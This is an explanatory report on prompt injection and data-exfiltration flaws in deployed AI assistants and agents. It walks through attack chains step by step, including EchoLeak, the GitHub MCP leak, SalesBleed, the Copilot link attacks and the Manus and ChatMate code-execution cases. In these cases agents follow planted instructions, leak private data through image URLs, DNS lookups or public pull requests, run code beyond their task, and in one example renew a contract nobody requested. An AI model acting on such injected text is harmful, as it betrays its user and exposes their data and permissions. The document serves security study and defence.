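# AI workflow vulnerabilities: how deployed AI systems leak data or misuse privileges, and how to classify and triage the flaws

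## What is an AI workflow vulnerability?

An AI workflow vulnerability is a flaw in a product built on a language model that lets an attacker obtain another person's data or act with another person's permissions. These products include email assistants, chatbots that search the web, coding tools and customer-service bots. They process text that strangers can write, and many can also send messages, change files or spend money. Problems arise when a stranger's text directs what the product does.

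A language model by itself only turns text into more text. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) contrasts the bare model, which has a single input and a single output, with an agent, which keeps information between sessions, plans a series of steps and uses tools such as web browsers, file systems and payment services. The same model can serve in both roles, because the software around it makes it an agent by letting it take several steps and call tools. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, calls this software the "harness", the layer that connects a model to its instructions, its tools and the computer where the work happens.

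### How the parts fit together

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that can read an employee's mail, search the company's files and send messages from the employee's account. An employee in the finance department asks it to summarise her unread mail.

Her request is a small part of what the model receives. The harness assembles one text, the prompt, from several sources. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, describe a typical design, which for the email assistant would look roughly like this:

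| Part of the prompt | Who can write it | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The operator | A standing description of the assistant's job and its limits |
| User's request | The user | The request for a summary |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add to the places the system searches | Company files that bear on the request |
| Stored memory | The system itself, from earlier sessions | A note that this employee likes short summaries |
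| Tool results | Whoever controls the source that the tool reads | The text of the unread messages |

The rows overlap in practice, since many systems fetch documents by calling a search tool.

The model cannot open a mailbox or send anything. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the company's developer documentation, describes a contract between model and application: the model emits a structured request, software runs it, and the result goes back into the conversation. That structured request is a tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out much the same loop. For the morning summary it would run as follows:

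1. The harness sends the model the prompt, along with descriptions of the tools it may call.
2. The model returns a tool call, in this case a request to fetch the unread messages.
3. The harness carries out the request, using the employee's access to her mailbox.
4. The harness sends everything back to the model: the original prompt, the tool call and now the text of the messages.
5. The model returns either another tool call or a final answer, which the application displays.

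The security problem arises because the text of the messages joins the operator's instructions and the employee's request in the same prompt, and the model cannot reliably tell the three apart. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens", which are the fragments of words that a model processes.

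A harness can label each part of a model's input, and Díaz and colleagues advise developers to keep trusted instructions clearly separate from outside text. They also concede that current models do not rigorously separate the two. Willison objected that the advice implies a solution that does not exist, and he seems to be right, given that concession. Labels may make a model less likely to follow instructions in outside text, but an operator can't rely on them to prevent it.

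The loop increases the risk because an agent that reads ten documents before answering gives outside text ten chances to redirect its plan. Displaying the answer also carries some risk, because an application that loads images or links from it may contact an outside server.

### Operator, user and attacker

The operator is the organisation that deploys the assistant. It chooses the model, writes the system instructions, connects the tools and sets limits on their use. Often a vendor runs the service and a customer enables it for its staff, so the two share the operator's role. OpenAI makes a vendor that hosts the agent largely responsible for securing the service and keeping customers' data separate, while the customer decides who may use the agent, what data it can reach and which actions need approval. A company that runs the agent on its own infrastructure is also responsible for the credentials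 and access controls.

The user is the employee. She may ask for anything her account allows, and the assistant has the same permissions while it works for her. For example, if she can open the payroll folder, the assistant can too.

In the simplest case, the attacker has no account or password at the company and can only send an email, which is enough to get text into the prompt. Attackers can also work inside the company. *The Devil is in the Context*, a taxonomy of prompt injection attacks (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), describes an insider whose email the system trusts because it trusts every internal sender. The paper adds that a trusted label neither guarantees that a message is harmless nor authorises every instruction in it. It is therefore safer to define untrusted content as any text the system reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written, including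 a colleague's email.

Security boundaries separate these parties, and the permission levels within a system, in ways the system is supposed to enforce. One boundary keeps outsiders out of the payroll folder. The company enforced it with passwords and access lists long before it bought an assistant, and those controls still work. But the assistant operates inside the boundary and reads text that comes from outside it.

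### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not authorise. The name dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Willison introduced it to many readers that September but credits someone posting as @himbodhisattva with using it four months earlier.

In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, reproduced an early demonstration by Riley Goodside on GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time. The prompt asked the model to translate a passage from English to French, but the passage was an instruction to ignore that task and output a taunt. The model output the taunt. The demonstration caused no harm, but it showed that customers of a translation service built on GPT-3 could override its instructions.

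Direct injection can do damage when the system controls something that the user should not control. For example, a customer might get a car dealer's chatbot to quote a large discount. But early attackers mostly tampered with their own sessions.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the instructions come from content the system reads, such as an email or a web page, rather than from the user. The attacker needs no access to the model. The researchers demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. They found that web page text invisible to human visitors could influence the Bing Chat sidebar when it read the page.

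They also sorted the ways the text can arrive. An attacker can leave it on a public page or in a code repository and wait for a system to retrieve it, or can email it to the target. An attacker can also trick a user into copying a passage from a website and pasting it into a chatbot. This last method falls between direct and indirect injection because the user enters the attacker's text, but it is closer to indirect injection because the user is still the victim.

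As AI products have expanded, so has the range of content that can carry malicious instructions. The Hacker News (2025), reporting on Google's defences, listed calendar invitations alongside emails and documents. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs against a job description. If a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it for interview, the system may treat that line as an instruction.

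An outsider could attack the email assistant by sending the finance employee what looks like a routine supplier query. The message also contains instructions for the assistant to find the company's salary file and send it to an outside address. When the employee requests her summary in the morning, the harness fetches the new mail and passes it to the model. If the model responds with a tool call to search the files and then another to send a message, the harness carries out both, because the employee has permission to do both. The attacker never logs in to anything. Security engineers call an assistant exploited this way a confused deputy, meaning a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

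The word "may" matters here. Models do not respond identically every time, and the same email might succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday.

Whether a passage is an injection depends on what the user asked for, so no list of forbidden phrases can settle it. Chang and colleagues imagine a document with the line "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user wants a summary of the document, the agent should treat the line as text to summarize and not send the report. If the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the same line is a legitimate command. The sender can matter just as much. A request for details of a stock market flotation might be ordinary business from a colleague but an attack from a stranger.

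### Why a jailbreak is different

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce content that its developer forbids. Willison's example is a user who coaxes a chatbot into writing a recipe for napalm. The developer has reason to care, and the public may too, but the user wanted the output and no other user's files were exposed. In the salary-file attack, the user is the victim, and the attacker's request need not involve forbidden content, because the assistant is meant to find and email files.

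Not everyone separates prompt injection from jailbreaking. Greshake and colleagues themselves count users who bypass content restrictions as performing prompt injection. A report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology likewise classified jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection. Willison called this a misclassification in January 2024. Two months later, Willison (2024) devoted a post to the objection, titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing".

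His reason is practical. Developers who think that prompt injection means embarrassing output tend to dismiss it as the model vendor's problem, even as they connect the model to their customers' mail. That is a strong argument for security teams to keep the terms separate, whatever the merits of the broader usage in academic work. Handling a jailbreak report means deciding what the model should be willing to write, which the model's developer can do but the security team usually can't. For an injection report, the team needs to find out whose data and permissions were exposed.

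### The two harms that bound the subject

An AI workflow vulnerability is a flaw in a deployed AI system that lets an attacker obtain another user's data or perform privileged actions on another user's behalf. Microsoft uses the same two criteria to identify the most serious prompt injection flaws in its severity table for AI systems.

To obtain data, an attacker needs an exfiltration channel, which is any path that carries data out of the system to a place the attacker can read. The email assistant's ability to send messages is an obvious one. Other channels are harder to spot, as researchers showed with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot made public in June 2025.

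A privileged action is one that needs permissions the attacker lacks but the victim or the system has. If the supplier's email leads the assistant to approve a false invoice by writing to the accounts department in the employee's name, the attacker has used the employee's authority, even though no secret has leaked. A privileged action can also be a leak, as when the assistant emails the salary file.

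The words "another user's" matter because a person who tricks an assistant into showing a file they could already open gains no new access.

Google includes a wider range of failures. Díaz and colleagues name sensitive data disclosure and rogue actions as the two main risks of agents, and Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* counts an action as rogue whenever it departs from the user's intent, whether by accident or through an attack. An agent told to "email Mike about the project update" might pick the wrong Mike and send him confidential material. In a similar example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. Some of the controls that prevent these failures also protect against attackers, but the failures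 are problems of reliability, and become vulnerabilities only if an attacker can cause them.

Some deliberate attacks also fall outside the two harms. Greshake and colleagues describe injections that bias a summary, promote a scam website or make an assistant useless to its owner. A biased summary doesn't move data or use anyone's permissions, but it can be the first step toward one of the two harms, for instance if it persuades the employee to enter her password on a fake login page.

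### CVE, CWE, CVSS and bug bounties

Security teams record and rank these flaws using a shared vocabulary that predates language models. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is the public identifier of one disclosed vulnerability. The CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a public catalogue of weakness types, so many CVEs in unrelated products can point to the same entry. CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) is the standard formula for scoring a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outside researchers who report flaws to it. Under Microsoft's published terms for its Copilot assistant, a flaw qualifies for payment only if the company did not already know of it, it is reproducible on the latest version of the product, and it rates as Critical or Important on the company's own severity scale for AI systems.

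## How can an attacker's text make an assistant leak private data?

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, privately showed Microsoft how one email could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Like the email assistant described earlier, it answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, files and chats that she can open. But Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out in *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, so the researchers had to find another way to get the data out.

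### EchoLeak, step by step

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, sets out the chain on behalf of Aim Labs. It ran as follows:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. Any outside address will do, and the attack does not depend on her opening the message.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question.
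3. Copilot searches for relevant material and finds the attacker's email. The harness puts its text into the prompt, next to the company's own documents.
4. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive item in the prompt and writes it into the web address of an image, which it includes in its answer.
5. The employee's browser displays the answer and automatically tries to load the image. The request goes to a Microsoft Teams service, which contacts the attacker's server and passes on the address with the secret inside it.

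Microsoft had placed several controls along this path. The first was a classifier, a model that checks incoming text for prompt injections before Copilot sees it, but it did not flag the email. Ravia attributes this to a shortage of realistic training examples, since an injection can be about any subject and in any tone.

At step 3, no control kept the stranger's email apart from the internal documents. The email would do nothing until an employee's question caused the assistant to retrieve it, and an outsider can't know what employees will ask. The researchers therefore wrote a long message with sections on common office subjects, such as onboarding and leave, so that many questions would match some part of it. This worked for various topics in their demonstration, though Ravia gives no success rate. Reddy and Gujral count step 3 as a breach of least privilege, the principle that a program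 should have only the access its task requires.

Ravia coined the term "LLM scope violation" for step 4, in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data elsewhere in the prompt without the user's consent. He argues that a narrower name helps engineers build narrower defences. In his commentary *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs its own term, because models have never been able to take the source of their input into account. Willison's argument is stronger, since Ravia himself compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged one to reach protected files, which is the familiar confused deputy problem.

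The attack could take only what was in the prompt. According to Ravia, the prompt contained the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had retrieved for the question, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and her organisation. An employee who asked about the holiday calendar would probably have exposed less than one who asked about a pending acquisition.

Microsoft's next control was a filter that removed external links and images from Copilot's answers. The filter missed some of the forms that links and images can take in Markdown, the simple notation for web text that Copilot uses to format its answers.

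The remaining obstacle was the browser, which enforced Copilot's Content Security Policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load images and other material. The policy blocked the attacker's server but allowed many other addresses, most of them Microsoft's. The researchers searched the list for a service that would forward a request to that server. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found the one in Teams, which required no action from her.

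Willison describes the Teams service as an open redirect, a page that sends the browser on to another address, but Ravia says a Microsoft server fetches the attacker's address itself. The difference matters when repairing a similar flaw because a browser can block a redirect to a forbidden site but can't block a request that another server makes.

Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee to the stranger's email, but the attacker's instructions also suppressed those citations. Reddy and Gujral write that she would have noticed nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

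Aim Labs called EchoLeak zero-click because it did not rely on any specific behaviour by the victim, and Goldman (2025), reporting for *Fortune*, described it as the first known attack of that kind on an AI agent. "Zero-click" is a slight overstatement, because the employee still had to ask Copilot a question. A team assessing a similar flaw would therefore want to know how often its staff use the assistant and for what.

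Aim Labs had a working attack in January 2025, and Microsoft finished repairing its servers in May, so the flaw was open for at least three months after that. Customers did not have to install anything. The two companies made the flaw public on June 11, and neither reported any real attacks. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, while Reddy and Gujral say only that there was no evidence of exploitation. The second wording is safer because customers would have struggled to check whether data had been stolen, since it left in a request to a Microsoft service. Microsoft could check more easily, but Ravia does not explain how Microsoft reached its conclusion.

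### Willison's three conditions

Willison explains EchoLeak with what he calls the lethal trifecta. In his account, an assistant is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. One way to test this is to remove each condition from EchoLeak and see how much of the attack still works.

Without access to private data, Copilot would have had nothing worth stealing, but this condition is hard to remove. The employee's mailbox meets two conditions at once, because her mail is private and strangers can send her messages. Cutting off Copilot's access to the mailbox would have kept out this email and protected her messages, but Copilot would still have had access to her files, her chats and the conversation itself. To remove the condition entirely, Microsoft would have had to sell companies an assistant that couldn't use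 any of their private data.

Removing untrusted content would also have stopped the attack. If Copilot had searched only material written inside the company, the stranger's email would never have reached the model. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in certain contexts, but acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information. For example, an employee asking what a supplier said last week needs Copilot to read the supplier's email. The exclusion would also have to cover every route into the prompt, including internal documents that quote outsiders. A classifier doesn't keep out all untrusted content, because it lets through whatever it fails to recognise.

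Without a way to communicate outward, the injection would still have worked. The model would have read the email, followed the instructions and picked out a secret. But it would then have shown the secret to an employee who already had permission to see it, and the attacker would have received nothing. Outward communication looks like the easiest condition to give up, since employees would lose little more than outside links and images in Copilot's answers. Microsoft had tried to remove it with a link filter and a browser policy, but a single service on the allowed list was enough to let data out.

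So the attack fails if any of the three conditions is missing. Willison also makes the stronger claim that any system with all three will have the same problem. One case can't establish that, and a model may sometimes ignore an injection. The conditions are most useful to a security team for finding exposed products before anyone has built a working attack. They apply only to data theft. An assistant that can't send data out might still delete a file or approve a payment on an attacker's instructions.

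The rest of this section examines the third condition in more detail, because data can leave a system in more ways than those used in the EchoLeak chain.

### Links and images

In the researchers' first version of EchoLeak, Copilot displayed a link with the stolen data in its address, and the employee had to click it. The researchers then switched to an image, which the browser loads without a click when it displays the page. The data is in the image's address, so the attacker only needs a server that records incoming requests and doesn't have to serve a real image.

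The technique was two years old by then. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, traces it to June 18, 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used prompt injection and an image to extract data from Microsoft's Bing assistant. Willison says that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. Ravia calls EchoLeak the first on the narrower ground that earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious document, or could take only a restricted kind of data. Even that claim is open to dispute, because Zenity says its chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, showed a "0click compromise" of Microsoft 365 Copilot at the Black Hat security conference in 2024.

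The weakness in the browser policy is general, because such policies approve whole sites, and a large site may offer hundreds of services. If any of those services will fetch an address that a visitor supplies, an attacker can use it to send data to anyone.

### Public writes

An agent that can publish text can leak private data in what it publishes, without using images or manipulated web addresses. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this on GitHub, where programmers keep software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by opening an "issue", and contributors propose changes in a "pull request", which everyone can read.

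Researchers demonstrated such an attack using GitHub's official connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside tools. They set up a test account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. They then opened an issue on the public repository that hid instructions for an agent in a seemingly friendly request. The account's owner asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus, then a recent Anthropic model, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and copied what it found into a public pull request on the Pacman project. This exposed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary. Nobody was harmed because the account was set up for the test.

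In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison found that a single connector in this case met all three of his conditions. It let the agent read private repositories, read issues written by strangers, and publish.

The agent made ordinary tool calls with the owner's permission, and no filter failed, unlike in the Copilot case. Coding agents routinely read private repositories and open pull requests, and each of these calls would have been harmless in another context. Invariant Labs therefore says that the flaw is not in the connector's code and that GitHub could not fix it alone. The firm recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have kept this agent from reaching the private data after it read the public issue. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but the reasoning holds without the product.

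One control could have stopped the leak. Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asks the user by default to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but it offers no figures. The claim is plausible for people who have to approve the same kind of request dozens of times a day.

Unlike an image request, a public write leaves a record that anyone can see. The pull request in the demonstration was public, so an owner or a stranger who looked at the project would have seen the leak. The attacker could not have controlled who else copied the data.

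An agent can also expose data without sending it anywhere. Chang and colleagues describe a coding agent that reads a malicious web page while investigating a software bug. Instructions on the page lead the agent to start a small web server on the user's machine and make the project files available through it over the internet. The agent then sends the attacker the server's address, and the attacker can download the files. A filter that searches outgoing messages for confidential text would miss this leak because the agent's message contains only the address.

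### DNS lookups

Before software can contact a website, it has to look up the site's numeric address by sending the site's name to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. The query normally ends up at a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data if the name in the query contains it, even if the page never loads.

Zenity's researchers used this channel against Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents that work with customer records. They disclosed the attack, which they called SalesBleed, on September 24, 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the attacker entered instructions for an agent into a Salesforce web form. Many companies put such a form on their website to collect potential customers' details, and each entry goes straight into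 the company's sales records. When an Agentforce agent later processed the record during normal business, it followed the instructions, looked up other records and leaked company names and deal sizes.

Salesforce's Trusted URLs control removes unapproved web addresses from an agent's output, but the DNS technique bypassed it. Zenity reported the flaws in June, and Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on August 18.

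The demonstration took only a few fields, but Zenity said an attacker could have written instructions to retrieve anything the agent's search tool could reach, including contacts and accounts. That seems right, so the agent's permissions limited what SalesBleed could take.

Zenity's researchers also listed three conditions that together make any such agent vulnerable: it reads records from outsiders, displays links or images, and has access to sensitive data. The list matches Willison's, except that displaying links or images is narrower than his third condition, since the GitHub agent leaked data without displaying anything.

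SalesBleed was the second such flaw in Agentforce in about a year. The Hacker News (2025) covered an earlier one, ForcedLeak, which Ravia described as a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce. He said Aim Labs had warned from the start that the problem was not limited to Microsoft.

### Copilot after EchoLeak

Microsoft's own assistants produced more cases in 2026. The security company Varonis disclosed three attack chains, in Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) and Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026). They compare with EchoLeak as follows:

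| Chain | Product | How the attacker's text arrived | What the victim did | How the data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | In an email that Copilot retrieved | Asked Copilot a question | Image request through Teams |
| Reprompt, January 2026 | Copilot Personal | In a link to Copilot | Clicked the link | Copilot's own web requests |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | In a link to Copilot | Clicked the link | Image request through Bing |
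| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Copilot Personal | In a link to Copilot | Clicked the link | Copilot's own web requests |

All four chains meet Willison's conditions. In each, the assistant could read the victim's data, received an attacker's text, and caused a request that sent the data out in a web address. The chains differ mainly in how the attacker's text reached the assistant.

Many AI products accept a prompt as part of a web address, so a link can open the assistant with the prompt already filled in. In Varonis's attacks, a link to a genuine Microsoft site contained the attacker's prompt, a technique Varonis calls parameter-to-prompt injection. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot ran the prompt in her logged-in session as though she had typed it.

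Text from a link arrives in the place reserved for the user's own request, so a defence that treats only retrieved documents as untrusted will let it through. Varonis therefore recommends treating prefilled prompts as untrusted. EchoLeak did not create this problem, because Copilot had at least some basis for treating an outsider's email as less trustworthy than the employee's question.

Reprompt works without the victim asking Copilot anything, which is why Varonis calls it fundamentally different from EchoLeak. But a Reprompt attacker had to persuade someone to click a malicious link to a real Microsoft address, which EchoLeak did not require. EchoLeak may not have been the easier attack, even though it is called "zero-click" and Reprompt "one-click", because the attacker had to wait for the victim to ask a question that brought up the attacker's email.

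#### Reprompt

Underhill (2026) reported the first of the three on January 14 in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*. It affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Varonis says business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were not exposed.

The Reprompt attack stole data by using Copilot Personal's ability to fetch web pages. The prompt in the link made Copilot request a page from the attacker's server with a piece of the victim's data in the address. Microsoft's safeguard removed sensitive data from only the first such request.

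The server's reply then contained the next instruction. In Varonis's test, successive replies asked for the user's location, what Copilot had learned about the user and a summary of the last conversation. Closing the Copilot tab did not stop the process. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed what the attacker meant to take, because most of the instructions were in the server's replies. Chang and colleagues classify attacks that spread their instructions over several inputs as "multi-payload", and warn that defences which check each input separately may miss them.

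Because Copilot itself made the requests, a browser policy like the one in EchoLeak would have had nothing to block.

#### SearchLeak

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which Varonis published on June 15, 2026, is the flaw most similar to EchoLeak. It affected Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's mail, calendars and files. A prompt in a link told Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Subject lines can be sensitive because services often put one-time login codes in them.

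Microsoft had a control for dangerous output here too, which converted Copilot's answer into plain text that a browser would not treat as an image. But the conversion happened only once the answer was complete, and Copilot displays its answers as the model produces them. The browser therefore requested the image from the unfinished answer before the control took effect.

The browser policy should still have blocked a request to the attacker's server. The researchers bypassed it through Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address a visitor supplies. Bing's server made the final request, as the Teams server had in EchoLeak.

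The list of allowed sites that Ravia published in 2025 included Bing. Anyone who checked that list for services that fetch outside addresses could have found this route a year earlier. Varonis now advises companies to check their own lists for such services.

Varonis argues that fixing any one of SearchLeak's three weaknesses would have broken the chain. This fits Willison's analysis, since the late conversion and the Bing service were both part of the route by which data left. ThaiCERT's advisory *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* says that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and that there were no reports of active exploitation.

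#### CoSnitch

The third chain again targeted Copilot Personal, where a prefilled prompt alone was no longer enough because the user had to press Enter. Varonis found an undocumented setting that made the prompt run as soon as the page loaded. The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot's explanation of why prompts could not run automatically.

CoSnitch could reach more data than Reprompt if the victim had connected other accounts to Copilot. Each connected account increases the amount of data an injection can take. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a plain-text password from a linked Gmail inbox. Varonis acknowledges that Gmail was not at fault, because the user had given Copilot permission to read her mail.

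Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches on August 18, 2026. Varonis says it has seen no evidence that anyone used the attack in the meantime.

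## How can text lead to a privileged action, and can the effect last?

The attacks on Copilot and Agentforce used an assistant's access to steal data. An attacker who can also make a system take actions may be able to run code on its machine, change a software project or take over an account. The model produces only text, so what the attacker can do depends on how the surrounding software uses that text.

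*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reviews published flaws in open-source AI software and describes three routes from a model's output to harm. The model can choose a harmful tool, or give harmful arguments to a legitimate one. It can write code or a database query that the software then runs. The software can also display or parse the output unsafely, so that the text itself has an effect. Each route ends at a sink, the point in a program where data has a security effect.

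### Tool calls

In the salary-file attack, the harness checked what the employee had permission to do, but not whether she had asked for it.

Coding agents have the same gap, and their tools are more powerful. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes agents such as Cursor, which run commands on a developer's computer with the signed-in user's full permissions. In NVIDIA's tests, Cursor's guardrails blocked a GitHub issue that tried to inject a command directly. But it installed a malicious Python package from a pull request, and the package ran hidden code. Developers install packages routinely, so a check for suspicious commands is likely to allow the installation.

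When an agent works on its own remote machine, an attacker who hijacks the agent gains that machine's permissions. Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind the 2023 attack on Bing, showed this with Manus, a general-purpose agent. His blog, Embrace The Red, describes the attack in *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*. Manus had a tool that could expose services on its machine to the internet without human approval. Injected text led the agent to use this tool on its internal code editor, then share the editor's address and password with the attacker.

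An attacker may not need to add a tool call. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the payment is expected, but injected text can change the account that receives the money. Chang and colleagues point out that checking which tools an agent calls, and in what order, can't detect this change. The harness would also have to compare the account number with one from a source the attacker can't edit.

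An AI agent that browses the open web becomes dangerous when it can also reach privileged services on the same computer. Microsoft (2026) described an attack called AutoJack, in which a single web page could lead to code execution on the computer running the agent. Microsoft's example was a prototyping tool that developers had run without safeguards, and the company advised isolating such prototypes rather than avoiding them.

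Automated software builds often run with no user watching. GitHub Actions, for example, runs a project's scripts whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a stranger opening an issue. Some teams have added AI agents to these scripts to sort issues or review code. In late 2025 the security company Aikido disclosed a pattern of flaws in such scripts, which it named PromptPwnd. The vulnerable scripts copied the text of issues or pull requests into the prompt of an agent that could run commands and had access to the project's credentials. A stranger could therefore write an issue that made the agent leak those credentials or alter the project.

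The permissions in PromptPwnd belonged to the project, not to a person using the agent. The teams had not checked whether an agent that reads strangers' text needed them. An agent that only sorts issues does not need permission to change code.

### Generated code and queries

Many products ask a model to write a small program or query because this is often the easiest way to answer a question about data. The product then runs what the model wrote.

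Langroid, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2025-46725). It affected LanceDocChatAgent, a component that answers questions about a collection of documents. Ma and colleagues' description of the flaw gives the following path:

1. The attacker gets text into the prompt, for instance by asking a question in a chatbot that uses the component.
2. The model returns a query plan, a structured answer with separate fields. One of them, `dataframe_calc`, is for a calculation.
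3. A normal calculation might be an average of some prices. The attacker's text makes the model put a malicious expression in the field instead.
4. Langroid passes the contents of the field to `pandas.eval()`, a function in the pandas data-analysis library that evaluates text as an expression.
5. The expression runs, which may let the attacker execute commands and take over the host computer.

The sink is `pandas.eval()`. Before calling it, Langroid should have checked that the field held only permitted calculations. The structured format did not help, because a query plan with all the right fields can still contain a malicious expression in one of them.

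The expression runs with the permissions of the program that hosts the agent. In a public chatbot, that could give an anonymous visitor the operator's access to the server.

The pattern dates back to at least 2023. Ma and colleagues cite a flaw from that year in LLMMathChain, the LangChain toolkit's component for solving maths problems, as another case in which an application ran code a model had written. Database queries carry a similar risk. If an application runs a model's queries through an account that can delete records, an attacker who controls the query can delete them too.

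#### Code execution in Manus

A 2026 attack on Manus began with an email. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Salt Labs, a security research team, tested the agent's connection to Gmail. The researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus warned the user that the instruction was malicious, but the researchers noticed that the agent had begun to follow it before a safety mechanism intervened.

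They then sent a small program in a disguised form that the mechanism did not recognise in time. Manus decoded the program, apparently to display the email's contents, and ran it on a server in the process. It warned the user only afterwards. Microsoft's control in SearchLeak had the same weakness, because it cleaned up Copilot's answer only after the browser had acted on it.

The program was a basic JavaScript statement. The test showed that an email could cause code to run in the agent's environment, but not that the code could steal credentials for connected accounts. A real attacker's access would have depended on which credentials the environment held and whether the code could read them. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it is no longer exploitable.

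Manus lacked a rule against executing anything found in an email. It relied on recognising malicious content, as Microsoft's classifier did in EchoLeak.

#### Escaping the sandbox

Products that run code written by a model usually do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. The sandbox limits harm but may have flaws. Rubrik Zero Labs, the research team of a data-security company, found that a malicious document could make Microsoft Copilot start its code-execution environment. The code then escaped the sandbox and connected back to a human attacker, who could send Copilot further instructions. The researchers reached the host machine and found a path to the victim's Microsoft 365 data. They called the attack ChatMate (CVE-2026-32193).

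In Langroid, the application ran code where its designers had expected a calculation. Copilot was supposed to run code, so the failure in ChatMate was the isolation around that code.

### Rendered and parsed output

A model's answer can do harm even if the model calls no tool and the application isn't designed to run the answer as code. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from November 2024, when a researcher showed that a prompt could make DeepSeek's web application display output containing a script. The victim's browser ran the script as part of the page, which let the attacker take over the victim's account.

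This is called cross-site scripting. The browser runs the script as the site's own code, so the script has the permissions of the victim's logged-in session. The standard precaution is to convert such text into harmless characters before displaying it, but the application didn't do this for the model's output. The demonstration used a prompt entered directly into the chat, so a real attacker would still have needed a way to get that prompt into the victim's conversation.

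Other programs that display text can have the same problem. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on a command-line assistant. A user asked the assistant about one customer in a spreadsheet, and a cell contained an instruction to put data from other rows into a control sequence, a string of characters that a terminal treats as a command. Neither the assistant nor the macOS Terminal program removed the sequence, so Terminal interpreted it and made a DNS lookup that contained the data. The lookup needed only Terminal's own network access. A log of the agent's tool calls would not have revealed the leak, because the model made no tool call to send the data.

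Harm can also occur before the harness checks a tool call against any policy, because a parser must first turn the model's text into that call. Ma and colleagues cite CVE-2025-9141, a flaw in the tool-call parser of vLLM, a program for running language models. If a parser evaluates part of the text as code, that code would run before the check and with the server's permissions, whatever the user or the tool had permission to do.

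### Rogue Agent

In July 2026 Varonis published details of a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building chatbots. Companies use the service for customer support, financial services and health care, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains how someone with permission to edit one chatbot could take control of others.

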